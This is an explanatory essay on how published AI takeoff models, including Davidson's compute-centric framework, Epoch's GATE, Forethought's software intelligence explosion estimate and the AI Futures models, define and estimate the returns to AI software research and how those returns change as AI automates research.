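# How published AI takeoff models make the returns to research change over time

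## What the returns to AI research are and what can change them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating a modest share of human work to automating all of it, and then surpasses human ability. Since 2023, several research groups have built quantitative models of this period. In these models, AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, and better systems do more of it, creating a feedback loop that may speed up progress. As AI improves, AI labour becomes more plentiful but further improvements become harder to find, and the balance between these two effects determines whether progress speeds up. Economists call the progress that an extra unit of research effort produces the "returns to research". A takeoff forecast depends heavily on its modellers' assumptions about what those returns are at the start and how they change as AI improves.

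Five models matter most for this question. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in June 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Its computational core is called the Full Takeoff Model. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, simulates how AI investment, automation and economic growth reinforce one another. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast and how far AI could improve through better software alone. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, comes with forecasts of when AI will reach a series of capability milestones. The same group's AI Futures Model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), replaces those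 forecasts with an explicit simulation that runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. *GATE* cites studies in which this number halved roughly every 9 to 16 months. Software efficiency (S) measures how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing power yields, relative to a starting date at which S equals 1. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives an example in which one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. With 2020 as the starting date, S would be 10 in 2025.

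Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by S. A company with 100 times as much physical computing power and software 10 times as efficient has 1,000 times the effective compute, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. A better chip design helps only chips made afterward, whereas a better algorithm raises the output of every chip already installed, and *GATE* builds this difference into its equations. Software could therefore improve without new chips. Accelerating AI progress driven by software improvements on a fixed stock of computing power is called a software intelligence explosion.

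Modellers define S differently. *GATE* expresses it as the number of "effective" operations that one raw operation is worth. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a broader unit that also covers gains in ability. They count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as running twice as many copies would. The choice of unit affects the returns a modeller reports, as the discussion of research taste below shows.

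### The Jones law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises the productivity of an economy. Researchers have since applied versions of it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and takeoff modellers have adapted it to AI software:

> growth rate of S = θ · S^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate, for example 50% a year. On the right, I is the research input, which can be the number of researchers, spending or, once AI does the work, the amount of AI labour.

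The parallel exponent λ determines how much the pace of progress rises when more effort goes in at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research staff doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises the pace by only 41%, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes".

The difficulty exponent β determines how fast the pace falls as software improves, with research input held fixed. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the pace. β is positive if new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, and negative if past discoveries make new ones easier. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1, so a constant number of researchers sustains exponential growth forever. With any positive β,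 a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

That leaves θ, which sets the overall pace. It makes a trajectory faster or slower without changing whether progress accelerates.

The returns parameter r is λ/β, the ratio of the two exponents. If research input and software both grow at steady rates, the right side of the equation is constant, so β times the growth rate of S equals λ times the growth rate of I. This means r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. With an r of 2, research input that grows by 10% a year eventually produces software growth of 20% a year. Under steady growth, cumulative research input grows at the same rate as current input, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Eth and Davidson define r in this second way, and Davidson's earlier report used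 the same measure, with a best guess of about 1.25 for software.

While humans do the research and their number grows exponentially, software also grows exponentially whether r is 0.5 or 2, so there is no threshold value of r at which the type of growth changes. This no longer holds when the workforce consists of AI.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computing power is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research input is proportional to S. Call the constant of proportionality c. The Jones law becomes:

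> growth rate of S = θ · S^(−β) · (cS)^λ
>
> = θ · c^λ · S^λ · S^(−β)
>
> = constant · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, which for positive β means r is above 1, the growth rate rises as S rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as S rises. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that an r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, in which S would reach infinity at a finite date. No physical system can do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

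Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes 12 months. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. If r is 2, then β is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, then β is 2 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the second takes 24 months.

| Software efficiency | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = 0.5 |
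|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 8.5 | 24 |
| 4 to 8 | 6.0 | 48 |
| 8 to 16 | 4.2 | 96 |
| Total | 30.7 | 180 |

If the first doubling takes a year, software becomes 16 times as efficient in about two and a half years with r = 2 and in 15 years with r = 0.5. With r = 2, infinitely many more doublings would follow in roughly the next ten months, according to the equation.

Eth and Davidson illustrate diminishing returns with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers, each system produces one paper a month, and every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of systems. If successive doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If the first doubling requires 2 papers and each later one requires 50% more than the last, the first takes 2 months, the second takes 1.5, and progress keeps speeding up. Each doubling requires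 more work than the last in both cases, but progress speeds up only if that work grows by less than the workforce does.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not by how much. If λ is set to 0.5, the same four doublings take about 38 months instead of 31 when r is 2, and about 87 months instead of 180 when r is 0.5. A lower λ means greater losses from parallel work, which bring both trajectories closer to exponential growth. Two models with the same r can therefore produce quite different forecasts.

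Progress can be fast in the near term even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Over a period that short, the starting pace matters as much as r.

### Four things that modellers call returns

The threshold result rests on a constant r and on research input that keeps pace with S. Takeoff models relax both assumptions, and discussions of "falling" or "rising" returns often run together changes that have different causes. A fuller version of the equation helps to keep them apart:

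> growth rate of S = θ · S^(−β) · I^λ · T · B

T is how skillfully researchers turn effort into progress, and B slows progress more and more as software nears the limit of what it can achieve. Both equal 1 in the plain Jones law.

**The starting value of r** is λ/β at the moment when AI takes over the research. Researchers estimate it from the record of human research, and Epoch AI's estimates for different kinds of software range from below 1 to above 1. These estimates describe r over the range of S that the data cover. They provide little evidence about r for software a million times as efficient, so holding r constant that far is a separate assumption.

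**A fall in r near a ceiling.** Eth and Davidson observe that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms, so there must be a best one. *GATE* adds that many standard algorithms already run as fast as mathematical theory permits. Modellers can represent the approach to a ceiling by lowering r itself as S climbs, as Forethought does, or by keeping λ and β fixed and letting B fall from 1 to 0, as *GATE* does. The second design is easy to misread because the published exponents stay constant even though each extra unit of research improves software less and less. In either design, if r starts above 1, progress speeds up for a while and then levels off instead of leading to infinity. The height of the ceiling determines how far software gets before levelling off, and Eth and Davidson regard that height as extremely uncertain.

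AI research requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. If that computing power is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the research input I. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. If each doubling of AI labour then raises research input by only 41%, input grows as the square root of S. The exponent on S becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so progress slows even though r is well above 1. Epoch AI warns, about its own threshold result, that the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth if software progress does little to reduce the computing power that experiments need.

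According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of Davidson's framework is three production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that sets how easily one input can replace another. In the function for software research, a limited supply of physical compute for experiments can hold back progress however much AI labour is available. More chips would relieve this bottleneck, but they would not overcome a ceiling on software, because they would not make a nearly perfect algorithm much better.

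As AI becomes more capable, it may get better at research as well as more numerous. The AI Futures Model centers on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, measured as progress per experiment. Suppose a capability term T, such as research taste, multiplies research output and grows as S^m, where S is the level of software. If research input is proportional to S, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ+m−β), and progress accelerates if λ + m exceeds β.

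Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that r is 0.5. As long as humans choose the experiments and their taste stays the same, m is zero and each doubling of software takes 41% longer than the last. If AI then takes over the choice of experiments and m becomes 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last. Measuring software by AI's total research output, as Eth and Davidson do, would include taste in the software unit and give returns of (λ + m)/β, which rise from 0.5 to 1.3. β is still 1, so ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate as before, but AI's judgement is improving fast enough to more than make up for it.

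Part of the disagreement between published models is therefore about classification, since one model may count better judgement as software while another lists it separately. The rest is substantive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* criticises Davidson and Houlden for relying mainly on trends in efficiency, arguing that taste would be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. But historical efficiency data come from research that humans directed, so they offer little direct evidence on how fast the taste of AI systems will improve. A modeller who adds a term for taste has to estimate m from other evidence.

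### How the models write these quantities

The papers differ more in their symbols than in their ideas. The symbol φ is especially easy to misread because it means the difficulty exponent β in *GATE* but 1 − β in Jones's original paper. AI 2027 does not appear in the table because its takeoff forecast has no exponents of this kind. Instead, it assigns each capability milestone a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone.

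| Quantity | Erdil and colleagues | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* | Forethought | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, S | A | software | S | software | S |
| Research input, I | I | software R&D input | R&D investment in dollars | cumulative research effort | research effort, which includes taste |
| Parallel exponent, λ | λ | "stepping on toes" parameter | λ | discussed separately from r | λ, for coding labour only |
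| Difficulty exponent, β | β | contained in the returns figure | φ | contained in r | β |
| Returns parameter, r | r | software doublings per doubling of cumulative spending | λ/φ | r | no single symbol |

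## Estimating the returns at the starting point

Using the steady-growth result above, the quickest way to estimate the starting value of r from past human research is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research input. Erdil and colleagues do this for US total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of about 0.27.

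### When the growth ratio misleads

The ratio equals r only if growth has settled at the pace that the research input can sustain. Otherwise the error can be large, as it is for computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time and measured research input by the number of tests the project's testing platform completed each day. Software efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4.

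They then fitted the Jones law itself. Added up over time, the law becomes:

> S(t₂)^β − S(t₁)^β = β · θ · ∫ I^λ dt

S^β therefore rises in proportion to accumulated research input, with the input at each moment raised to the power λ. The researchers added random noise to this model, including occasional jumps, and searched for the exponents that made 255 observations of Stockfish's progress most likely. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, for an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

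With those exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain software growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast, so applying the simple ratio means treating a temporary pace as permanent. The fitted value is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the chess data do not rule out accelerating progress.

### Epoch's estimates for other software

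For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years. A single growth rate cannot determine λ, β and θ, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r was very wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37. They measured research input by the number of people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

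| Software | Measure of progress | Efficiency growth | Growth ratio | Estimated r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Computing power needed for training | Doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Data needed to learn Atari games | Doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 |
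| Logic (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | Solving efficiency | Doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Solving efficiency | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Chess, 2013–2024 | Computing time needed for a given strength | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |

Only the interval for logic solvers is entirely above 1, and it is based on the weakest output figure. The researchers derived that figure from a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

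The data constrain r more tightly than the exponents that compose it. For image recognition, the median λ is 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0. Taken literally, the median means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. A modeller who needs λ to calculate how quickly progress speeds up has to get it from another source.

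Researchers disagree about which row deserves the most weight. Epoch AI relies most on chess, where the data are best. Eth and Davidson prefer image recognition because, unlike most of the other software, it uses deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. The estimate of r is just below the threshold for chess and just above it for image recognition, so this choice alone can change the forecast from slowing to accelerating progress.

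### Problems with the input and output data

The intervals in the table don't include the error from choosing the wrong measures of input or output. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a field is young, a narrow measure of input often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Their image-recognition count includes only authors whose papers are labeled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Deep learning was a small field in 2012, so this count probably grew faster than the wider research community whose ideas the field used. A broader count would therefore raise the estimate of r.

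A count can also be too broad. Eth and Davidson compare a 28% annual improvement in the median class of algorithms with growth of roughly 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. They advise special caution about this figure. That caution is justified because most programmers do not invent algorithms, so growth in their number is a poor measure of growth in algorithm research.

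On the output side, researchers infer software efficiency from performance on particular tasks rather than observing it directly. The same improvement can save more computing power in a large application than in a small one. Epoch AI adds that the r = 1 threshold is exact only if S measures how much research AI can do on a given set of chips. The image-recognition data instead measure how much computing power it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. This mismatch may be small for image recognition. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI measurements in which the computing power needed to run a system halved every 15 months and the power needed to train one halved every 16 months.

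It is also hard to confirm that research input drives the measured progress at all. In the US productivity data, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that their measure of research had no effect (p = 0.13). They could reject it in the chess data (p = 0.004), although promising results may have attracted more testing as well as resulting from it. The other four estimates can't be tested this way because they have only one growth rate per field.

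### Forethought's adjustments from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it for the case where AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation without the adjustment for capability gains.

| Adjustment | Change | Forethought's r | r without the capability adjustment |
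|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | Starting value | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Capability gains | × 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Fixed experiment compute | × 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed hardware scale | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Worsening returns before full automation | − 30% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The capability adjustment converts Epoch's figure, which measures doublings of training efficiency, into the broader unit Forethought uses, the equivalent copies of the AI described above. Developers can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model, and the adjustment is the number of doublings of copies that model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2.

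Post-training improvements are gains that developers make after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. Eth and Davidson suggested that these and other gains that stack with better training might raise r by up to a factor of 2. They cited an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that post-training gains were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as gains from better algorithms. Forethought chooses a smaller factor because such techniques may have diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same. Neither calculation includes the people who develop these techniques in the research input. If their number grew faster than the number of image-recognition researchers, even 1.45 is too high.

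The next two adjustments account for human researchers having more computing power every year. This let them run more experiments of a given size, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the data came from chips. Forethought applies only a small discount for this, on the grounds that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments that a company can run has not risen.

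Growing hardware also let researchers look for algorithms at untried scales, where easy discoveries may have remained. To estimate this effect, Forethought compares two studies of image recognition. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch found a doubling time of 9 months. Forethought multiplies r by the ratio of the two. But OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch's in 2022, and the methods differ in other ways, so the ratio may reflect more than the scale of hardware.

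The last adjustment covers the years before full automation. Forethought expects returns in software to fall toward the lower levels found in most other fields. It assumes that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude (OOM) of progress and reaches zero at software's ceiling, 10 OOMs away. Starting from 1.7, r falls by 0.17 per OOM, or by about 0.5 over the three OOMs of progress that Forethought expects by 2030, which leaves it at about 1.2. However, the 10 OOMs are an estimate of the distance that remains after full automation. Measured from three OOMs earlier, the distance is 13 OOMs, and r would fall only to about 1.3.

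The resulting estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about 58% of the probability above 1. Most of the factors behind it are judgements rather than measurements. A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that readers would take the formal presentation of such guesses as evidence. The concern is reasonable here, because small changes to the factors move r across the threshold of 1. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

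### How much is a more capable model worth?

Forethought's conclusion that progress will probably accelerate depends on the factor of 2 for capability. With a factor of 1.7, as the machine-learning experiments suggest, r would end at almost exactly 1, and with a factor of 2.5 it would end at 1.5.

As a check, Forethought also estimates r without capability gains. It lowers the estimate of 1.4 to about 1 to convert training efficiency into running efficiency, raises it to between 1 and 2 for post-training improvements, and concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. This check omits the main calculation's three downward adjustments, which together cut r by 70%. Applying them would leave r between 0.3 and 0.6, so on Forethought's own assumptions, efficiency gains alone would not produce accelerating progress.

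*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the document behind AI 2027's takeoff dates, argues that a factor of 2 is much too small. It says Davidson mainly measures software progress "down", by how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. It argues that modellers should also measure progress "up", by how much more computing power old algorithms would need to match new results.

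The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a 2015 algorithm needed 10²⁰ operations to reach some level of performance and a 2025 algorithm needs 10¹⁸. Software has then become 100 times as efficient, measured down. Suppose also that the 2015 algorithm would need 10²⁴ operations to match what the 2025 algorithm does with 10²⁰. Software has then become 10,000 times as efficient, measured up. That is twice as many doublings for the same research effort, so r is twice as large. The measures agree only if extra computing power helps old and new algorithms equally.

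Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore have a sound point about direction, but they offer little evidence about size. Their main illustration is that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without matching the best chess engines. If no amount of computing power would bring an old algorithm up to the new standard, progress measured up is infinite and r has no finite value to put into the Jones law. The feedback loop also depends on how much the new model speeds up research, and the computing power an old algorithm would need to match that model may be a poor guide to this.

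Their own forecast implies an r of about 4. With Forethought's other adjustments unchanged, that would require a capability factor of about 6.7. A model trained with twice the effective compute would then be as useful for research as about 100 times as many copies of the old one. Forethought assumes that training efficiency, including post-training gains, has recently doubled every six months. At that pace, a year of software progress is worth 16 times as many copies if the factor is 2, and about 10,000 times as many if it is 6.7.

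An estimate of 10,000 copies seems far too high for research tasks that last year's model can already do. For tasks it cannot do at all, 16 is too low, and perhaps no number would be enough. The right average depends on which tasks hold research back, and narrowing it down would take experiments that compare better models with more copies of weaker ones. Forethought's evidence is also thin, since it comes from toy experiments and differences between humans, and neither covers systems far beyond human ability.

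Both sides also reduce the question to the size of a single number. Forethought applies the capability factor once, before its simulation begins. Each later doubling of training efficiency brings the same capability bonus as the one before, and r can only fall from its starting value. If better judgement becomes more valuable as AI overtakes human researchers, no single factor can represent that increase.

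### How to check a published value of r

The estimate of r depends on the unit used to measure software. If one doubling of training efficiency equals k doublings in another unit, changing to that unit multiplies r by k. Epoch's estimate of 1.4 becomes 2.8 when software is measured in parallel copies, where Forethought puts k at 2. It becomes 0.7 to 1.4 when software is measured in running efficiency, where Forethought puts k between 0.5 and 1. These figures all describe the same research record, so two published values may differ only because they use different units.

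The estimate also depends on the unit of input. *GATE* relates software progress to dollars of research spending, which buy both researchers and chips. Erdil and colleagues note that doubling a large research budget may not double the real input, because the extra demand raises prices. In that case, returns per dollar are lower than returns per researcher.

Next, check whether the estimate credits researchers with progress that extra computing power made possible. Forethought's model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Under steady growth, that implies:

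> software growth ÷ headcount growth = r for labour alone × (1 + compute growth ÷ headcount growth)

If useful experiment compute grew as fast as headcount, the simple ratio is twice the true r for labour, so Forethought's reduction would be from 4 to 2 and the final r would be about 0.8. Its actual reduction, from 4 to 3, is correct only if useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as headcount. Forethought's argument about the size of experiments is a reason to expect slower growth but does not establish the figure of one third.

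The same distinction affects comparisons between models. Forethought's median values for λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25, which give a ratio of 2.4. Its r is 1.2, half that ratio, because it counts the returns to labour alone. Comparing this r with a plain λ/β from another model can make Forethought's assumed returns look much lower than they are.

Finally, the calculation should count each change only once. Eth and Davidson point out that developers can use a gain in training efficiency to run a model on less compute or to make it more capable, but cannot use the whole gain for both. A calculation can also double-count declines in r. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes the decline it expects before full automation. When Forethought starts its model with today's AI and simulates those years, it goes back to 1.7 and lets r fall from there, because starting at 1.2 would subtract the same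 decline twice.

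## The compute-centric framework: automated research tasks and a software ceiling

The later models build on Davidson's 2023 framework. *GATE* extends it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used its treatment of diminishing returns in part of their AI 2027 forecast. In Davidson's framework, more capable AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, which increases the research input. A separate returns parameter sets how much software progress that input produces.

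### From effective compute to automated tasks

At each step, the simulation multiplies spending on the largest training run by the computation each dollar buys and by software efficiency. The product is the run's effective compute, which Davidson measures as the number of operations the same result would have required with 2020 algorithms. In the best-guess scenario, AI trained with 10³² of these operations can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI trained with 10³⁶ can perform all of them.

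Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. The report counts AI as able to perform a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Automating the task also requires the computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it.

The four-OOM gap between 20% and 100% is a guess based on weak and conflicting evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about five OOMs. The correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests only about two. The gap could exceed five OOMs if some tasks require AI to learn from months-long exercises while others need only a few seconds of work per example. Davidson considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

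In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson describes three feedback loops. Better AI attracts more investment, speeds up the design of cheaper chips and speeds up research on algorithms. All three increase the effective compute of the next training run, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do.

Investment speeds up at a point Davidson calls "wake up", when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks (a footnote in the summary gives 3%). Human labour in software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%. The share of the world's computing power that runs AI software researchers also rises quickly, to a cap of about 20%.

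### Research input as automation rises from 20% to 100%

Suppose human researchers divide their time evenly among all research tasks, and AI then takes over a share x of the tasks. The humans move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much work as before. If AI does at least as much work per task on its own share, total research input rises by a factor of at least:

> minimum gain = 1/(1 − x)

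AI may do far more work per task than this, because there can be many more AI workers than humans. The tasks still left to humans limit how much the extra work helps. In Davidson's model, a parameter called ρ sets the strength of this bottleneck, and a more negative ρ means that abundant work on one task makes up less for scarce work on another. With unlimited AI workers, the gain is:

> maximum gain = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

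Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The evidence for this value comes from other parts of the economy, and Davidson calls it only weakly relevant.

With a limited AI workforce, the gain falls between these two bounds. If there are A AI workers for every human researcher, and each matches a human on the tasks it can do, the same production function gives:

> gain = [x^1.5 · A^(−0.5) + (1 − x)^1.5]^(−2)

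The table applies these formulas, with A set to 100 in the third column.

| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum gain | Gain with 100 AI workers per human | Gain with unlimited AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 28 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 73 | 1,000 |
| 100% | – | 100 | no limit |

When 20% of research tasks are automated, adding AI workers beyond the first hundred per human achieves almost nothing, because humans still do most of the tasks. At 90%, the number of AI workers matters much more. At 100%, research input is proportional to the number of AI workers, and the r = 1 threshold depends on this proportionality.

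The example leaves out the experiment-compute bottleneck, which caps research input even at 100% automation in the full model. Davidson's "wild guess" for chip research is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would speed up progress about 100-fold.

The formulas also depend on humans moving immediately to the remaining tasks, which Davidson lists as a limitation. If displaced humans do not move, the maximum gain at 50% automation falls from 8 to 4, and the minimum gain disappears. The problem is smaller if AI automates part of every job than if it eliminates whole jobs, because people who keep their jobs can shift their time to the parts that remain.

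### Why automation does not change r

In Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, the best guess for r is 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware (measured in computation per dollar). When cumulative software spending grows by 25% a year, software grows by about 31% a year. These are continuous growth rates, so software doubles about every 2.2 years.

Suppose software research has reached this steady pace and AI then automates half of the research tasks overnight, with 100 AI workers per human. According to the table, research input becomes 6.6 times as large. If we ignore losses from parallel work, software growth jumps to about 206% a year, or a doubling every four months.

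If automation stays at 50% and the AI workforce grows only as fast as the human one, this burst fades, even though r stays at 1.25. The new research adds to the cumulative total, so each further doubling of that total takes more work. Software growth gradually returns to 31% a year, but software ends up about 11 times as efficient as it would have been without automation.

Progress keeps accelerating in the simulation because the share of tasks that are automated and the number of AI workers both keep rising. Better software raises the effective compute of the next training run, which automates more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more AI workers. Cheaper chips and higher spending also increase both automation and the number of AI workers. Accelerating software progress in this model is therefore not evidence that r is above 1, because that threshold applies to software progress on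 a fixed stock of computing power.

### The default value of r

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Davidson's best guess in 2022 was that r would be 2 at the time of full automation, but the published summary gives a figure of 1.25 for software. Different units may partly explain the gap. Davidson counts a doubling of software when algorithms use physical computation twice as efficiently, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland count doublings in the value of AI labour, which also rises when AI becomes more capable.

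The r of 1.25 also depends on a deliberately cautious estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. Most measurements Davidson considered had algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, but the model uses 2.5 years on the assumption that progress toward human-level AI is slower. With the same estimate of spending growth, which Davidson calls shaky, a doubling time of two years would give an r of about 1.6, and one year would give about 3.1. An r of 2 is well within this range, but the published model's default is 1.25.

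### How r behaves near the software ceiling

Davidson's model has a ceiling on software efficiency and another on computation per dollar. In a footnote, Davidson writes that returns to research get worse as software and hardware approach these ceilings. The figure of 1.25 is therefore only the starting value of the returns parameter.

The summary gives no formula for this decline and no value or range for the software ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland report a default ceiling of 10¹², or 12 OOMs of improvement, but also give no formula. Readers can check the core file of Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, which runs the simulation, and the spreadsheet that supplies its inputs. Epoch labels the code as work in progress.

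The formula matters because the same starting value and ceiling can produce very different outcomes. If r fell by an equal amount with each OOM, the rule Forethought later adopted, it would drop from 1.25 to 1 after 2.4 of the 12 OOMs, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would then begin to slow. If r instead stayed at 1.25 until the last OOM, which also fits the description in Davidson's footnote, progress could accelerate for 11 OOMs.

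The ceiling has much less influence on the period before full automation. At the 31% annual growth that human research alone would sustain, 12 OOMs of software progress would take almost 90 years. In Davidson's ranking of the seven parameters that most affect takeoff speed, software returns come fourth, behind the training requirement for full automation, the effective compute gap and the losses from parallel research. The ceiling is not among the seven. The model's main forecasts are therefore a weak test of its default ceiling of 10¹².

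The spreadsheet gives conservative, best-guess and aggressive values for the model's inputs. Epoch's instructions treat them as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, but the sampling method Davidson describes in the summary never goes outside the conservative and aggressive values. What a range from the spreadsheet means therefore depends on which procedure produced the results.

### Progress after full automation

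In his summary, Davidson estimates about a 65% chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", his earlier name for a software intelligence explosion. He writes that total AI cognitive output would grow by "several" orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo and Lifland give Davidson's median estimate as two to three orders of magnitude of effective compute if the event happens.

If r were 1.25 and nothing else slowed research, progress would certainly accelerate until returns worsened. The probability of acceleration is only 65%, partly because software may have become much harder to improve by the time AI does all the research. Progress could also stall while researchers wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that take months. If training human-level AI needs little computing power, there may also be too few chips to run a large AI workforce.

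Davidson still expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation. In the best-guess scenario, a company that could train human-level AI would have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it, while only tens of thousands of people work on leading AI software. Davidson assumed only that AI would raise the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold, and concluded that the first doubling of software would take a month or less.

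That estimate assumes that software already doubles about once a year. The main model instead assumes a doubling every 2.5 years, so a tenfold speed-up gives a first doubling in three months. Superintelligence could still follow within a year, but that would depend more on later doublings coming faster than the first.

These statements come from separate arguments, because Davidson designed the main model for the years before full automation. He thought the run-up to human-level AI was more likely than the period after it to produce a fast takeoff, and that people disagreed about it more. Kokotajlo and Lifland also caution that the main model is not meant to predict what happens once AI does all the research.

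In the compute-centric model, capability affects research mainly through the share of tasks that AI can do, which cannot exceed 100%. Once AI can do every task, better software means more AI workers on the same chips. The model also allows for AI advantages such as faster thinking, but Davidson's summary doesn't describe any quality, such as research taste, that keeps improving as software does. If much better AI researchers would also choose much better experiments, extending the model past full automation would understate progress. It would overstate progress if the software ceiling were much lower than 10¹².

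### The 2023 forecasts and their revisions

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs. The median date at which AI could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance of it happening before 2030. Among the simulations that reached this point by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years, and 80% of them took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

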